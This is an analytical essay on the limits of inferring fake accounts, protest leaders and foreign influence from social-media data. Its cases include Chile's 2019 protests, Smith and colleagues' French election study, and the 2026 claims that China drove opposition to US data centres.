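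Facebook disabled the Tunisian activists' accounts through what it admitted was a mistake. It deliberately removed the event page for the 2018 Washington counter-protest, and local organizers lost their work because one of the page's other hosts was fake. A lower false positive rate would have helped the Tunisians but not the Washington organizers, who needed Facebook to transfer the page to one of its genuine hosts.

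In November 2025, X instead began publishing some of its own evidence. Each profile now shows the country or region where X believes the account is based. Within hours, users found popular accounts that posed as patriotic Americans but that X placed in Africa, South Asia or Eastern Europe. This information was useful to readers who had taken those accounts for fellow citizens, and only X could have provided it.

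Some of X's location labels were wrong. X placed Motasem Dalloul, a journalist in Gaza, in Poland, and opponents took this as proof that he was a fraud. He replied with a video of himself among ruined buildings in Gaza. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, acknowledged problems with the data for older accounts, and the company soon withdrew a separate label showing the country where a user had opened the account. X warns that travel and VPNs can affect the location shown.

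In Iran, an analyst who took the label "based in Iran" as the mark of a genuine protester could have trusted officials and suspected protesters. The government blocks X, so most Iranians reach it through a VPN, which can make them appear to be abroad. When X introduced the labels, Iranians noticed that some officials and journalists appeared to be connecting directly from inside the country, which suggested the state had given them unfiltered access.

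A correct location label can also make a genuine account look inauthentic. An exile who campaigns from Berlin for a movement in Tehran may be accurately labeled as being in Germany, but she deceives no one unless she claims to be somewhere else.

### What appeals can measure

We might be able to estimate how often platforms misjudge genuine groups if they published how often they reverse findings of inauthenticity, but the figures they do publish are too broad. In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten content removals the previous month might have been mistakes. That estimate covers posts removed under any rule, from nudity to hate speech, and doesn't cover accounts. Through 2025, Meta's regular enforcement reports gave the number of fake accounts it had disabled, but no matching figures for appeals.

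Some outside bodies publish the results of appeals against platforms' decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes with platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, reported in September 2025 that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions had gone against the platform, including default decisions made because the platform did not send the disputed material. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews a small number of the company's decisions, overturned the removal of a comment by a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2021. CJR notes that Facebook had removed the comment as bullying because it called another user a "cowardly bot". A count of reversals would include this case, although Facebook had not questioned whether the supporter was real.

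Even a reversal rate for only the accounts disabled as fake would be hard to interpret. If a platform disabled 100,000 accounts as fake in a year and 10,000 of them were genuine, the genuine users would appeal more often than the operators of fake accounts, but most of them still would not appeal.

| | Genuine accounts | Fake accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
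| Appealed | 3,000 | 900 | 3,900 |
| Restored | 2,400 | 45 | 2,445 |

Although 10% of the platform's decisions were wrong, it could truthfully report that it had reversed only 2.4% of them, and its critics could truthfully reply that 63% of appeals had succeeded. Neither figure is the true error rate. To find that, someone would have to investigate a random sample of all the disabled accounts, including those whose owners never appealed.

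Reversal figures also don't show how long the correction took. Meta restored the No Kings account the same day, which would look like a success in a table of appeals, but the organizers could not post again until early evening on the East Coast.

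## Inferring leaders from a network map

Even if a group's members are all real people, someone may still be directing them. Estimating from network data who directs or drives a group is called leadership inference. Analysts often do this by drawing a network map, in which each account is a point and a line joins two accounts if one has reposted, mentioned or replied to the other. They then look for the accounts in the most important positions.

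An account can be prominent on the map because many people share its posts, because it took up the cause before most others, because it connects groups that otherwise have little contact, or because its owner gives instructions that others follow. People who give instructions are often prominent for the other reasons too, but a singer whose one post about a protest gets a million shares is prominent only because many people shared it.

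Analysts commonly rank accounts by one of these measures:

- Degree is the number of lines an account has. On a map of reposts, it shows who is popular.
- PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages, also reflects popularity, but attention counts for more if it comes from accounts that get a lot of attention themselves.
- Betweenness is the number of pairs of other accounts whose shortest route across the map runs through the account. (If a pair has several equally short routes, each counts as a fraction.) It can show who is a bridge.

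None of these can show who was early, because that requires dates. They also can't show who is in command, because a line on the map means only that somebody reposted a message.

### A journalist between two groups

Suppose two protest groups each have an organizer and four supporters. Within each group, everyone replies to everyone else's posts, but the groups have no public contact with each other. A journalist covering both groups exchanges replies with two supporters in each, but not with the organizers, who avoid the press.

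| Account | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 4 | 25 | 0.083 |
| Each supporter who talks to her | 5 | 9 | 0.103 |
| Each organizer | 4 | 0 | 0.084 |
| Each other supporter | 4 | 0 | 0.084 |

All 25 shortest routes between a member of one group and a member of the other run through the journalist, so she has by far the highest betweenness, even though she directs nobody. The supporters who talk to her have the highest degree and PageRank only because they talk to her. The organizers score the same as ordinary members.

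An analyst could correctly report that removing the journalist's account would disconnect the two groups on the map, even though the groups may never have communicated through the journalist.

Suppose the two organizers also talk in a private chat. If the analyst could add a line for that chat to the map, the journalist's betweenness would fall from 25 to about 9.3, and each organizer's would rise from 0 to about 10.7, the highest on the map. Betweenness would then identify the right people, but public data do not include the chat.

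### What the data leave out

Much of a movement's communication is private. In *¿Representan los datos de medios sociales a Chile?*, an essay prompted by Chile's 2019 protests, Baeza-Yates estimates that about 68% of Chileans used WhatsApp that year and only 8% used Twitter. Most analyses relied on Twitter because it was the only large platform where everything was potentially public, while WhatsApp offered researchers no public data.

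Researchers often collect posts by hashtag or keyword, which excludes everyone who discusses a protest without using the chosen words. An organizer who does most of her work by phone may not appear, while someone who adds the hashtag to every post will rank high. The first person in the sample to use a hashtag can look like the founder of a movement that began weeks earlier under another name.

*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) explains another way Twitter's data distort the ranking. If one person reposts a tweet and a second person finds it through the first and reposts it too, the data show both as having reposted the original author. The author's popularity is real, but the data don't credit the person who passed the tweet on, so a map of reposts can hide bridges. Di Marco and colleagues had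 to guess the real path by assuming that people repost from the most recent reposter they follow.

### Estimates based on timing

Some methods use the order of posts to estimate who influences whom. Transfer entropy measures how much A's past posts help to predict B's next one:

transfer entropy from A to B = uncertainty about B's next post given B's past − uncertainty given both A's and B's pasts

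A Hawkes process is a model in which each post raises the rate at which other people post. With two accounts, A and B, B's posting rate at any moment is a base rate plus a boost from each of A's earlier posts, and each boost fades with time. Software finds the boost size that best fits the recorded posting times. If B often posts soon after A, the estimated boost will be large.

These methods use information that a static map lacks, but a common cause can still make one person appear to influence another. Suppose a news agency has a 50% chance each hour of publishing a story about a protest. One follower, A, shares each story at once, and another, B, shares it an hour later. A's posts then predict B's perfectly. The transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit, the highest possible value for a yes-or-no event, and from B to A it is zero. An analyst who fitted a Hawkes model would also attribute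 almost all of B's posts to A, even if the two had never heard of each other. Including the agency in the model would solve the problem, but only if the analyst knew that both people followed it.

### What one account caused

A more ambitious approach estimates what would have happened without a particular account. Smith, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic detection of influential actors in disinformation networks*, tried this on the 2017 French presidential election. They collected about 29 million tweets from a million accounts in the month before the vote and used software to sort the tweets into topics. They chose two topics by hand, one in English and one in French, that consisted of unproven claims about Emmanuel Macron's finances.

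A classifier scored how closely each account resembled accounts from known influence operations. In tests, it had 96% precision and 79% recall. These figures do not measure influence, although readers could easily mistake them for the accuracy of the whole system. Most of the labels used to produce them came from rules of thumb, such as whether an account had no profile description or followed more than 3,000 others.

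Smith and colleagues had no list of the operation's accounts in the French-language network. To compare their classifier with Botometer there, they labeled an account as part of an operation if it belonged to a community that spread the claims against Macron. Under this rule, 63% of the accounts were positive cases, and the classifier's precision was 82% to 85%. Flagging a French voter in one of these communities who believed the claims and repeated them would therefore count as a correct detection.

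The estimate that bears on leadership came afterwards. For each account, Smith and colleagues defined

impact = average, over all accounts in the network, of (tweets if this account takes part − tweets if it does not)

Nobody can observe both outcomes, so they fitted a statistical model of how the claims spread and used it to fill in the missing one. The model allowed for each account's popularity and community. These are some of the results for the English network:

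| Account | Tweets | Followers | PageRank | Estimated impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT America, a Russian state broadcaster | 39 | 386,000 | 2,706 | 1.55 |
| Jack Posobiec, an American activist | 28 | 23,000 | 4,690 | 1.43 |
| "Pamela Moore", an Internet Research Agency account | 10 | 56,000 | 97 | 1.65 |
| An account the researchers left unnamed | 12 | 19,000 | 151 | 0.41 |

The Pamela Moore account has a lower PageRank than the unnamed one but the highest estimated impact of the four. Smith and colleagues count this as a success because the account was already known to belong to the Internet Research Agency. But knowing who ran an account doesn't show how far the claims would have spread without it. If the average covers all 1,897 accounts in the network, an impact of 1.65 means that an account with ten tweets caused about 3,100 others. This is possible, since a claim can pass through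 many accounts, but it is a model estimate that no experiment has confirmed.

A high-impact account doesn't necessarily direct others either. The news agencies AP and Reuters were among the highest-impact accounts in the part of the network where journalists reported on the claims. Smith and colleagues expected this and never suggested that the agencies led anything. They were looking for influential accounts, whether real or fake.

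### Why similarity looks like influence

These impact estimates depend on the assumption that the model accounts for everything that affects both whom people are connected to and how much they post. Smith and colleagues state this assumption. Shalizi and Thomas had already shown, in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010), why it is hard to satisfy.

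"Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies" opens with a question that parents ask: "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump after his friend Joey because Joey inspired him, because they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge is falling down. In each case, an observer sees one friend jump and then the other.

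The argument rests on these premises:

1. People have lasting traits that the data do not record, such as how strongly they feel about a cause.
2. People with similar traits are more likely to be connected, a tendency that sociologists call homophily.
3. These traits affect what people do, both yesterday and today.
4. One person's past behaviour can directly influence another's only if the two are connected.

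By the third premise, what Joey did yesterday is evidence about his traits. Because he and Ian are connected, it is also evidence about Ian's traits, and so about what Ian will do today. Joey's past behaviour will therefore predict Ian's even if Joey has no influence on him. Collecting more data of the same kind cannot distinguish influence from similar traits, because both can produce the same data. The analyst needs additional assumptions or outside knowledge.

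For example, suppose half of a movement's supporters are keen and post on 80% of days, while the other half are casual and post on 20%. Supporters are connected only to others of their own kind, and nobody influences anybody. Ian and Joey are connected. If Joey posted yesterday, Ian has a 68% chance of posting today, and if Joey did not, the chance is 32%. Controlling for Ian's own past behaviour only narrows the gap. If Ian also posted yesterday, his chance of posting today is about 76% if Joey posted and 50% if he did not.

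Comparing statistical effects across one-way connections can suggest influence where there is none. Some researchers had hoped to detect influence this way. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so a stronger effect in that direction would seem to be good evidence of it. But when Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people without any influence, the difference between the two estimated effects still pointed in the direction expected from influence in about 77% of the networks. This happened partly because the simulated people preferred to name friends with middling traits, so those who were named differed systematically from those who named them. The same error could easily arise on social media, because well-known activists also differ from their followers.

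*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that connected people tend to share an environment as well as traits. For example, two neighbours may join a protest on the same evening because both heard the police helicopter, rather than because one influenced the other.

Shalizi and Thomas suggest partial remedies, such as dividing the network into communities and treating membership as a stand-in for the unrecorded traits, which is close to what Smith and colleagues did. This works only if the communities capture the traits that matter, and a large community of supporters will include both keen and casual ones. A platform could avoid the problem by running an experiment that hides an activist's posts from a random half of her followers and compares the two halves, but outsiders cannot do this.

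### Organizers of "leaderless" movements

Studies of protests suggest that the people who join early are often not the ones who spread the message. In *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network*, González-Bailón, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues (2011) followed about 87,600 Twitter users during Spain's May 2011 protests. Those who joined early had no typical position in the network, whereas those who set off large cascades of messages tended to be central. An analyst who looked for the first protesters at the centre of the map could easily have missed them.

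Barberá, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests*, studied several protests, including those over Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013. They removed accounts from each network in layers, starting with the least connected. The outer layers held the great majority of participants, most of whom did very little, but together they contributed about as much to the spread of protest messages as the committed core did. A list of the top 50 accounts would leave out nearly all of these peripheral participants.

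These studies are about how messages spread, but somebody still has to choose the time and place of a march. The sociologist Paolo Gerbaudo interviewed activists in Egypt, Spain and the United States for *Tweets and the Streets* (2012). He argued that movements which called themselves leaderless still had leaders, because the people who ran the main pages and accounts shaped where others gathered and in what mood. He called them soft leaders because they avoided giving orders or presenting themselves as in charge. Jo Freeman had made a similar point about the women's movement in her early 1970s essay *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, arguing that groups which refuse to choose leaders end up with informal ones whom nobody can hold to account.

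Claims that a decentralized movement has leaders are sometimes correct. Wael Ghonim's memoir, for example, confirms that one hidden administrator had a large say in Egypt's protests. But a soft leader can only propose action. If thousands come on the date she names, we still don't know whether they would have stayed home if she had told them to. Analysts can reasonably use network rankings to choose whom to interview about this, but not as a substitute for the interviews.

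### Chile's "Big Data" report

In October 2019, a student protest against metro fares in Santiago grew into nationwide unrest, and more than a million people marched against President Sebastián Piñera. That December, the newspaper La Tercera published details of a "Big Data" report on the protests that the government had given to prosecutors. Dazed's *The influence of K-Pop is being linked to the Chilean riots* describes the report as a 112-page analysis of 60 million comments. The report called young protesters K-pop fans and listed the genre as a foreign influence, alongside Russian news networks and celebrity activists. In February 2020, the Subsecretaría del Interior (2020), part of Chile's interior ministry, quoted a citizen's request in its reply. According to that request, the report also named the singer Mon Laferte as the main influencer and placed 31% of the people who wrote "agitation"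 messages outside Chile.

It is unclear who commissioned the report. Firstpost's *Surge in South American political protests linked to Russian trolls on Twitter* says Piñera's government did. But in a January letter refusing to release the report, the Subsecretaría del Interior (2020) wrote that the government had neither commissioned nor paid for it, and that a third party had given it to the national intelligence agency. The letter is the more direct source, though by then the ministry had good reason to distance itself from the report.

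Baeza-Yates notes that Alto Analytics, now Constella Intelligence, later published what appeared to be a summary. Constella's *Protests in South America* gives at least some idea of how such a report could reach its conclusions, though nobody has confirmed that the two are the same work. Constella ranked influence using a method it compares to Google's for web pages. Piensa Prensa and ChileOkulto, two blogs that published videos of police violence, came first and third, and the Russian broadcaster RT came ninth. Mon Laferte and the footballer Claudio Bravo were also among the most influential profiles.

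This is a plausible list of people and outlets whose posts were popular. Treating it as a list of people driving the protests would mean counting a footballer who had expressed concern about inequality as one of them. Constella says that inequality and distrust of institutions came first and that influence campaigns did not create the unrest.

The company also treated very active accounts as a sign of "information disorder", because 0.5% of accounts in Chile had produced 28% of the posts. These accounts averaged about 58 posts a day for two weeks, which a committed protester could manage by reposting. The busiest account posted more than 20 times an hour around the clock, which one person is much less likely to have done unaided.

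The figure for foreign participation depends on what one counts. The citizen's request applies the 31% to people who posted "agitation" messages, while Firstpost applies it to posts. Constella found that 30% of comments with a known location came from abroad in the first week and 14% in the third. These figures would include Chileans living abroad. DFRLab's *Venezuelan “chavista” accounts take an interest in Chilean protests* (2019) reports that accounts in Venezuela used the protest hashtags, but found no sign that those accounts had made the hashtags trend in Chile.

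Baeza-Yates shows how the choice of cut-off alone can make foreign influence look larger. He invented 250 users, 5% of them foreign, and ranked them by number of followers. Foreigners had 20.8% of the followers among the top 20 users, but 11.3% among all 250. An analyst who reported only the top 20 would nearly double the foreign share, even though the figures were accurate.

He also offers a simple explanation for the K-pop finding, that young protesters like K-pop because young people do. Age accounts for both their taste in music and their protesting, much as a love of thrills could explain why Ian both befriended Joey and jumped. People also often follow accounts they disagree with, so a list of whom protesters follow doesn't show whose views they share.

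### The influence of coordinated accounts

Even accounts that do belong to an operation may have little influence. Di Marco and colleagues measured the influence of accounts labelled as coordinated in repost cascades from the 2019 British election, using data from Nizzoli and colleagues' study of coordination. They counted the ordinary accounts that had reposted directly from the labelled accounts, and compared this with the most that the same number of accounts could have reached from the best positions in the cascade. Across 4,116 cascades, the labelled accounts did well mainly in small ones. In larger cascades, they often reached only about 10% of the maximum. The labels were based on similar retweeting, so some of these accounts probably belonged to keen party supporters.

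The results were different for state-backed operations that Twitter had identified. Di Marco and colleagues simulated the spread of a message that each recipient had a 30% chance of passing on to each of its contacts. They started the message either from an operation's accounts or from the same number of accounts in the network's innermost layers, which they found by the kind of peeling that Barberá and colleagues had used. Most of the Iranian operations, and those from Ecuador and Cuba, spread the message better than the innermost accounts did. Operations from Russia, China and Thailand generally did worse.

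These simulations measure an operation's potential to spread a message, not what it achieved. The networks included only the operation's accounts and other users who posted the same hashtags at the same time, so the operation may look more central than it was on Twitter as a whole. Even so, the variation between countries means that an analyst who finds an operation inside a movement cannot assume its influence there was large or small.

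No published study appears to have checked leadership inference against a movement's known organizers and reported how often it names the wrong people. The 96% precision in Smith and colleagues' paper measures resemblance to known operations, and Di Marco and colleagues start from accounts that somebody has already labelled. Researchers could run such a test on a past protest whose organizers are willing to be named, but a ranking would be unlikely to do well. If 20 people organized a movement of 10,000 and an analyst named the 100 highest-ranked accounts as its leaders, at least 80 of those names would be wrong, even if the list included every organizer. The false positive rate would be only 0.8%, but in some countries those 80 people could go to prison for organizing a protest.

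## From some fake accounts to a claim about the whole movement

Naming the wrong leaders puts particular people in danger. Treating a few fake accounts as the source of a movement discredits everyone in it, because it implies that their opinions are somebody else's work. The argument usually runs like this:

1. Some of the accounts that promote the cause are fake.
2. People in country X run them.
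3. X's government directs those people.
4. The accounts reached genuine users and influenced them.
5. Therefore the movement is the product of X's government.

Each claim depends on the ones before it, so the doubts accumulate. An analyst who is 80% sure of each of the four premises, given the earlier ones, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true (0.8⁴). Even if they are all true, the conclusion does not follow, because an operation can influence some people in a movement that would have been almost as large without it. The conclusion is about this quantity:

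share due to the operation = (size with the operation − size without it) ÷ size with it

If an operation brought 500 people into a movement of 10,000, it recruited 5% of the members. Calling the movement a product of the operation implies that the operation recruited close to 100% of them.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Why weaker evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are fake | Platform records, or a hand check of a random sample | Genuine supporters also post alike |
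| People in X run them | Login records, or the operators' own files | Location labels can be wrong |
| X's government directs them | Contracts, payments or instructions | Spammers and sincere supporters live in X too |
| They influenced people | Reactions from genuine users, or an experiment | The number of posts measures only the operators' work |
| The movement is their product | Evidence of what would have happened without them | The operators may have copied the movement |

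### What OpenAI and X found about data centres

In 2026, American politicians and investors made this argument about opposition to the data centres that AI companies need. They could cite real operations.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on 10 June, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The operators of one group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", asked ChatGPT in simplified Chinese for English comments and cartoons about data centres raising electricity bills. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted these alongside links to genuine news stories. The operators also had ChatGPT edit their work reports, which covered how to build believable personas and avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial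 governments.

This is unusually good evidence for the first two premises, because OpenAI could read what the operators asked for. It also gives some support to the third, although OpenAI quotes no instruction from a client to attack data centres. The other group of accounts mainly criticized US tariffs and technology policy. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments, but OpenAI could not determine which institution the operators belonged to.

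OpenAI found no evidence that the data-centre posts had spread meaningfully beyond the operation. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) quotes Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, telling reporters that this was "not a case of an influence operation creating a debate". OpenAI's statement that the debate already existed is more credible because it goes against its interest. The company needs data centres and would benefit if people saw opponents of data centres as pawns of China.

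On 27 August, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. It said that 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, then looked for the posts in a Clemson archive of data from suspended accounts. According to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026), Linvill searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts whose posts had drawn no engagement.

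These figures do not cover all 200 accounts, because some may never have used the hashtag. They may also miss some of the 59 accounts' posts, since Linvill said each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, which would make at least 118 posts. Still, the accounts he found had almost no audience, and X's announcement about them drew 3.2 million views.

The two disclosures probably overlap. OpenAI's report lists the same obscure hashtag and describes similar cartoons and links to stories about electricity auctions. A reader who took X's announcement as independent confirmation of a growing campaign may therefore have counted one small operation twice.

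### What the opposition looked like without the accounts

Opposition to data centres was already strong before January. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) cites the research firm Data Center Watch, which found that in 2025 local opponents blocked or delayed dozens of projects, together worth more than $150 billion in potential investment.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of respondents opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in February and March. The University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July. Majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) were opposed. People's expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed over the same months. This suggests that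 they were reacting to the buildings themselves, though a campaign about electricity bills might also have raised opposition without changing those expectations.

The increase came after the January posts that Linvill found. The timing alone doesn't show whether the posts caused it, because opinion may also have shifted over the winter. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) cites polls by the news site Heatmap that found registered voters evenly split in August 2025 and 71% opposed by the following May.

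The small size of the operation is a stronger argument. Suppose all 200 accounts posted three times, and every post reached 1,000 different American adults and changed all their minds. That would be 600,000 people, or about 0.2% of adults. The increase in the Pennsylvania survey was 12 percentage points, or around 30 million people. Even on these unrealistically generous assumptions, the accounts would explain about a fiftieth of the increase and none of the opposition that existed before it.

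This calculation covers only the accounts that X singled out. Other foreign actors also took part in the debate, and their reach may have been greater. But the calculation still shows that X's finding cannot support the claim that China created the opposition.

### How true findings became a false claim

Some people made the claim before either company had published anything. In Box Elder County, Utah, hundreds of residents protested against a planned 40,000-acre data centre. Its lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, then accused the organizers of being proxies for the Chinese government. Richards (2026) reports in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that O'Leary called his evidence "irrefutable", later said he had "no evidence", and now faces a defamation lawsuit.

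At an event in May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum made a claim about the whole movement while alleging foreign money in only part of it: "It's not organic and local, some of this is foreign-sourced dark money." Brumfiel (2026), in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, found similar suspicions among technology investors, who could not directly link their projects' opponents to China.

Industry groups cited the locations of accounts as evidence. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes posts the groups had collected from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland. The groups attributed such posts to China, its proxies and countries in its sphere of influence, but admitted they couldn't say precisely how many came from China or its proxies. One post about a data centre in Georgia was based on reporting in the New York Times. Elena Schlossberg, an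 activist in Virginia, said she knew the opposition was organic because people all over the country had asked her for help. That put her in a good position to judge the people who had contacted her, but not the other accounts.

On 4 June, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues wrote to the FBI director and the president's science and technology advisers to ask for a briefing by 18 June. Their letter, quoted in Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026), cited investigations that had allegedly found foreign adversaries "engaged in a coordinated effort to slow U.S. growth in AI development". The investigations came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, and Power the Future, a group that campaigns against environmentalists.

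*Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) notes that these reports do not establish that foreign governments coordinated directly with any particular American campaign. They point to funding, overlapping messages and ideological agreement. Overlapping messages are poor evidence of coordination, because an operation that wants to blend into a movement will copy its messages. The overlap would look much the same whether the operation led the movement or followed it.

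Funding is a more serious matter, but it is evidence for a different claim. The Bitcoin Policy Institute says charities tied to a Swiss and a British billionaire have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups, and much of this money now goes to organizations opposing data centres. If so, voters may reasonably want to know, but the funding would not make the groups' members fake or either billionaire an agent of China. Masley grants that groups funded by a billionaire sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party have helped block data centres in one or two places. To show that such a group was decisive, researchers would need to find out what local residents would have done without it.

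Guthrie's wording became stronger within one statement, published in WNKY's *Guthrie requests investigation of ‘campaigns working to slow American AI progress’*. He first said that foreign adversaries "may be attempting to influence decisions" about data centres. In the next sentence he said Americans deserved to know "who is bankrolling the disinformation campaign". The request for an investigation was reasonable, but he was already assuming that a disinformation campaign existed and that someone was funding it.

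After OpenAI published its report, these claims could be cited alongside some real evidence. In a July letter to the Justice Department, Representative Gooden's office (2026) cited OpenAI's finding about ChatGPT accounts together with the Bitcoin Policy Institute's claims. A reader could easily take proof of the finding as proof of the claims. In a June letter, Senator Cotton alleged a foreign network led by the Chinese Communist Party, but he was more careful about the public, writing that Americans "certainly have valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources.

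The day after X's announcement, Walker's (2026) article appeared under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, which stated as fact an effect that X had not claimed. Walker was more accurate in the article itself, writing that the 200 accounts had tried to influence Americans and calling the organic opposition "very real". Hinderaker (2026) wrote in *Who’s Behind Attacks on Data Centers?* that the opposition had spread "in part, at least, because it is funded by the Chinese Communist Party". He offered X's finding as support, but X had said nothing about funding. A commentary in The Daily Wire went further, citing unnamed experts for the idea that bots were prompting states to ban data centres.

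Some of the people harmed had only written something that fake accounts shared. One of X's screenshots showed an article from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site. The site's owner had to tell the Free Beacon that he had no relationship with the accounts and had not paid for the promotion (*Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*).

### Effort and impact

DiResta's team constantly said that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact, which is the main problem with the fourth premise. Her example comes from October 2022, when Twitter released posts from six fake networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three of which it had connected to China and three to Iran. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes.

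A headline about 700,000 foreign tweets would have been true and sounded alarming. Some of the 592,333 tweets may have had readers, since people can view a tweet without liking it. But an operation's own accounts can like its posts, so the remaining 16% may not all have reached genuine users. The most popular tweet drew 31,303 engagements, so a post can succeed even when nearly all the others in its network fail.

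The security company Alethea documented foreign accounts and state media that had amplified criticism of data centres in the first half of 2026. Richards found that nearly every example involved translating, reposting or reframing the work of American journalists and researchers, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea told him that it had not tried to measure impact, and that "to suggest so would be dishonest". But it had already blurred the distinction between effort and impact by warning in its report that the activity could lead to stalled permits and abandoned projects.

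Looking for such operations while they are small is still worthwhile. Linvill thinks X probably suspended the 59 accounts before they could gain any following, so their failure may be partly due to X's enforcement and doesn't show what they would have achieved without it. OpenAI saw work reports describing a plan for long-lasting accounts, with backups and repeated testing of topics and audiences, and operators who test many messages need only one of them to catch on.

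They can also reuse an earlier method. OpenAI compares the campaigns to one in 2022, when Spamouflage used fake accounts to attack an Australian company's plan for a rare-earths plant in Texas. Before then, some of the Internet Research Agency's fake Americans had gained tens of thousands of followers each. Researchers can measure the impact only of operations that somebody has found, which may not be the best ones.

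Fake accounts that reach many people may not change their minds. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2020) surveyed American Twitter users in late 2017 and found no evidence that interacting with Internet Research Agency accounts had changed their political attitudes over about a month. Most of the users who interacted with those accounts already had strong opinions. The study could have missed small or slow effects, and it did not test whether fake accounts can bring people to a protest they would otherwise have skipped. The "Resisters" page suggests fake accounts can at least help publicize a protest.

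### Politics or money

X said that one in a thousand accounts in the bot farm had posted about AI and energy policy. A government's wish to influence politics is only one possible reason for running such a large network.

Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, tested this on a different set of accounts. In a complete archive of posts that X classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026, they found about a million accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese. They counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one had posted it more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts, which gave 734,173 accounts.

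The criterion relies on repetition, so it could also flag genuine people, but other evidence suggests that most of these accounts were not ordinary users. The typical one was active for less than two days. X had suspended 97% of them, compared with 22% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. When Ichikawa and colleagues applied the same test to a single month, it flagged 63% of the Chinese-language accounts and 11% of the Japanese-language ones. The Japanese figure is a reason for caution because we don't know how many of those accounts belonged to people who just repeat themselves.

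| Content of the coordinated accounts' posts | Share |
|---|---|
| No recoverable message | 29.88% |
| Everyday topics | 23.57% |
| Offers and appeals involving money | 22.62% |
| Praise and good wishes | 18.26% |
| Sexual and dating offers | 2.54% |
| Political claims | 0.038% |

A language model sorted the texts into categories. Human coders often disagreed with it, but correcting its labels would have lowered the political share only from 0.038% to 0.035%. The accounts posted about 495 million times, so 0.038% is nearly 190,000 posts. Someone who collected only those posts could truthfully report a vast number of political messages from coordinated Chinese-language accounts, yet completely mislead readers about what the accounts were for.

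Ichikawa and colleagues also compared the two motives during a surge in posting on 13 November 2024. Two days earlier, a driver had killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, and a government might have wanted to bury discussion of the attack under other posts. Five days before the surge, X had begun basing its payments to users on engagement from paying subscribers instead of on advertisements shown among replies. The timing fits both motives, but the wording of the posts fits the payment motive better. Of the coordinated accounts' 207,534 posts containing text, only three used words about the attack. Words about the payment scheme appeared in 2.4% of their posts, about seven times the rate among other Chinese-language users.

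Ichikawa and colleagues call this finding tentative, because posting by the other Chinese-language users rose about sevenfold on the same day and a change in how X classified posts could be the cause. They found no political event or change in X's rules that would explain a larger surge in 2025, though the posts were again largely offers of money.

The study cannot show that Chinese state operations are rare. It left out accounts that wrote mainly in Japanese, which a campaign to influence Japanese voters would presumably use, and it could not detect operations that vary their wording. Spam can also conceal a political campaign. Graphika reported in 2019 that Spamouflage hid political messages among unrelated posts.

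But the study does show why "Chinese accounts" should not be read as "the Chinese government". The same applies to accounts run from other countries. Pro-AI groups pointed to "Indiana Life", a Facebook page run from Bangladesh with 44,000 followers, which repeatedly posted that data centres would harm the state. A similar page, "Kansas Life", was also from Bangladesh. These pages probably mislead readers about who runs them. Their owners may be working for a government, or they may have noticed that angry Americans click on posts about data centres. The posts could look the same in either case, so telling the two apart could require payment records. The two can also overlap, since the company OpenAI described was apparently both a business and a state contractor.

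### Hamilton 68 and #ReleaseTheMemo

In an earlier American case, the list of suspect accounts was wrong from the start. In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched Hamilton 68, a public dashboard that displayed the hashtags and links popular among 600 Twitter accounts. The Alliance said the accounts were linked to Russian influence efforts, but kept the list secret. It described the list as including openly pro-Russian accounts, accounts run by Russian troll farms, and people around the world who amplified Russian themes, knowingly or not.

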